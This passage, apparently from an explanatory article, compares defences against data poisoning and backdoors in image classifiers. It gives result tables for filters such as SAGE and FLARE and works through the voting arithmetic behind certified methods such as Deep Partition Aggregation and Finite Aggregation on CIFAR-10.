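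EPIC left the success rate at 30% in the same test (six successes in 20), although Yang and colleagues had reported that it cut the rate from 40% to 0% on ten of the benchmark's Tiny ImageNet datasets. The difference between six in 20 and none in ten could be due to chance. If the true rate were the same in both tests, all six successes would fall in the larger group about 7% of the time.

### Finding the first poisons

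SAGE's main drawback is that someone must first find two poisoned images. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured for pixel-only changes and a 1% poisoning budget, an inspector would have to look at about 1,430 images to flag two poisoned ones, and would also flag around 130 clean images. An expert would then have to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

The method is therefore better suited to cleaning up after an attack than to routine screening. A curator who has traced a strange prediction to a few altered images could use them to find the rest. This works only if the known poisons resemble the unknown ones, so poisons from a second attacker using another method might escape. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if the expert mistakes a poison for a clean image. They used two clean images per class on CIFAR-10, or 20 in total, and the same rule would require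 400 clean images on Tiny ImageNet.

### Weaker results against backdoors

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested it against Narcissus and the three triggers that Nguyen and colleagues had placed on hard-to-recognise images, using 500 poisons (1%) for each attack. They compared SAGE with Confusion Training and three other filters. Activation Clustering divides each class into two groups by their features and deletes the smaller group. SPECTRE deletes images that stand out from their class in unusual directions of feature space, and FLARE checks every layer of the network for unusual values. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

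| Trigger | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Small patch | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 80.7 | 7.0 |
| Second picture blended in | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 56.8 | 10.2 |
| Wave pattern | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 7.2 |
| *Clean accuracy, range* | *94.5–95.2* | *92.8–94.9* | *90.2–94.7* | *90.5–94.3* | *91.5–94.8* | *45.9–55.1* |

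FLARE has the lowest attack success rates on three of the four triggers, but its classifier gets about half of ordinary images wrong, which makes it useless on CIFAR-10. Among the filters that keep the classifier usable, SAGE does best on the three triggers with hard images and worst on Narcissus. Even so, the blended trigger still works on 46% of images, which is a serious weakness because the attacker can try again with another photograph.

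### Changing how the network trains

Some defences keep every image and change how the model is trained. Data augmentation needs the least computation of these, but an attacker who uses gradient matching can account for it when making the poisoned images.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint pixel patterns. Peri and colleagues found that a feature extractor trained this way stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, accuracy was 85.2%, compared with about 94% for ordinary extractors.

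A related method creates new poisons during training and labels them correctly, so that the network learns to ignore such perturbations. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, with 40 epochs of training and a perturbation bound of 8/255, a medium-strength version lowered gradient matching's success rate from 25% to 1% and accuracy from 92.5% to 90.7%. It also lengthened training from 15 minutes to two hours. At 16/255, 35% of attacks still succeeded against the mildest version.

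Differentially private training limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise, so no single image can affect the weights much. It lowered the attack's success rate to 2% after 200 epochs, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.7%.

Image purification uses a generative model to redraw each training image, aiming to remove the attacker's perturbation and keep the content. Even simple blurring can remove some of the perturbation, although the Checkerboard tests showed that an attacker can partly adapt to it. Purification can't help when the attacker has changed only labels.

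Attackers who know which defence a victim uses can often adapt their poisons to it, so good results against existing attacks don't guarantee protection against new ones.

### Deep Partition Aggregation: one network per part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

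1. A hash function, meaning a fixed rule that turns an image into a number, assigns every training image to one of k parts. Levine and Feizi add up the image's colour values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. A separate network trains on each part.
3. To classify a new image, each network votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

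Each image belongs to one part of the training set, so adding a poisoned image changes the training data of only one network. At worst, the attacker controls that network's vote.

This holds only if nothing else about the dataset affects the other networks. The part an image is assigned to must depend only on the image itself, not on its position in a list, because otherwise one insertion could shift thousands of images into new parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

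### How many poisons a prediction can withstand

Suppose class c wins with n_c votes and another class j has n_j. The most damaging thing a poison can do is to turn a vote for c into a vote for j, which narrows the gap by two. After r poisons, c has at least n_c − r votes and j has at most n_j + r. Class c is therefore certain to win if

n_c − r ≥ n_j + r + t_j

where t_j is 1 if j wins ties against c and 0 if it doesn't. Solving for r and taking the most dangerous class j gives the largest number of insertions or deletions that the prediction is sure to withstand:

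r = (n_c − max_j (n_j + t_j)) / 2, rounded down

For example, 50 networks classify a picture of a dog, with 27 votes for "dog", 13 for "cat" and 10 for "frog". In CIFAR-10, "cat" has a lower class number than "dog" and would win a tie, so one is added to its 13 votes. This gives r = (27 − 14)/2 = 6.5, which is rounded down to 6.

| Poisons added | Votes for "dog" | Votes for "cat" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
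| 0 | 27 | 13 | Dog |
| 6 | 21 | 19 | Dog |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | Cat, by the tie rule |

A defender would use the guarantee in reverse, since they have only the possibly poisoned dataset. They can count the votes and conclude that, if the attacker made at most six insertions or deletions, the clean dataset would have given the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, because the networks can make mistakes even without poisoning.

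Altering one training image can change two votes. Suppose the colour values of a frog picture add up to 368,640. Dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 40, so the picture belongs to part 40 of the 50. If the attacker's changes raise the total by 13, the remainder becomes 3. Part 40 then loses a clean image and part 3 gains a poisoned one, which may change both parts' votes. The prediction in the example can therefore withstand six added poisons but only three altered ones. Most targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 alter existing images, so the lower number is the relevant one.

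*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on unpoisoned data. The defender applies the formula to the votes on the image with the trigger.

### What the guarantee costs on CIFAR-10

Using more parts gives more votes and raises the formula's upper limit, which is k/2 for k parts. It also leaves each network with fewer images to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on CIFAR-10.

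| Parts | Training images per network | Accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

With 50 parts, at least half the test images are guaranteed to get the correct label even if the attacker adds nine poisons (0.018% of the training set) or alters four images (0.008%). The benchmark's attacker alters 500. An actual attack might need many more poisons than the guarantee allows for to bring accuracy below half, but the guarantee doesn't cover attacks of the size researchers usually test.

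The vote is much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, which reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10. It makes around 2,500 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images, whereas a targeted attacker usually wants to cause just one. Part of the gap comes from the older, weaker network design that Levine and Feizi used, but most of it probably comes from training each network on a fiftieth of the data.

### Better ways of counting votes

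*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves on DPA by splitting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several networks. A poison then affects several votes out of a larger total. DPA's guarantee allows for every poison taking a vote from the winning class. With Finite Aggregation, some of the affected networks usually vote for another class already, so the worst case is milder. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee by up to 3.87 percentage points.

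*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In the example above, the ten networks that voted for "frog" now vote for either "dog" or "cat", whichever they score higher. If seven of them choose "dog", it wins by 34 votes to 16, and the formula gives 8 instead of 6. The attacker could also try to change which classes reach the second round, so the full calculation includes those attacks too. In this example they are harder, if most of the networks that voted for "cat" score "dog" higher than "frog".

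The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that are guaranteed to be classified correctly after a given number of training images are inserted or deleted. The same percentages hold for half as many altered images. The "averaged" versions train several networks on each part of the training set from different random starts and average their scores before the vote.

| Method | Parts' worth of data | Networks trained | 10 changes | 20 changes | 40 changes | 60 changes |
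|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | 1/250 each | 4,000 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 22.0 | 11.1 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1/250 each | 4,000 | 48.3 | 40.7 | 26.4 | 14.6 |
| Finite Aggregation | 1/50 each | 800 | 48.9 | 19.9 | – | – |
| DPA, averaged, with run-off | 1/50 each | 800 | 52.7 | 27.5 | – | – |
| DPA, averaged, with run-off | 1/50 each | 1,600 | 61.5 | 47.6 | – | – |

The last row is by far the best. Oddly, doubling the number of networks raised the share at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%, while the same step on the German traffic signs raised it by less than half a point. Rezaei and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the other rows are a safer guide to what these methods achieve. Even in the best row, 20 changes means ten altered images, or 0.02% of the training set.

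The run-off adds almost no computing time. With 250 parts, training one network per part took about three hours on a graphics processor, and training Finite Aggregation's 4,000 networks took about 47 hours.

### Why larger guarantees are hard to get

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests a limit to this approach. Roughly, it proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean training images, a dataset of N images can tolerate only about N/n poisoned images. If that is right, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient networks, and the remaining way to improve the guarantee would be to learn from fewer images.

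If attackers can change only labels, the defender can trust the images and train a feature extractor on all 50,000 training images without using the labels. The defender then only has to train a last layer on each part of the training set. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this setting was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 wrong labels (0.8% of the training set).

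Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improved on that approach in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* by dropping the assumption that one wrong label is enough to change a network's vote. They calculated how many wrong labels each vote could withstand, using a theory of extremely wide networks that makes the calculation exact. If every vote in the dog example took five wrong labels to change, the attacker would need 35 wrong labels instead of seven. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation gave a guarantee up to 26.5% larger for the median test image than using 1,000 parts without it.

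Neither result protects against clean-label poisons, which would corrupt the shared feature extractor. A defender could avoid this by using an extractor trained on other images, but the guarantee would then hold only if nobody had poisoned those images.

Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues all tested their methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but not on Tiny ImageNet, where they would probably do poorly. Dividing Tiny ImageNet into 50 parts would leave each network about ten images per class, and even a single network trained on all 500 per class gets two images in five wrong. The traffic signs give a rough comparison, since dividing that dataset into 100 parts left about nine images per class. Signs are much easier to tell apart than the animals and objects in Tiny ImageNet, and there are 43 classes instead of 200, but the vote was still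 only 55.9% accurate, and only half the test images withstood four changes.
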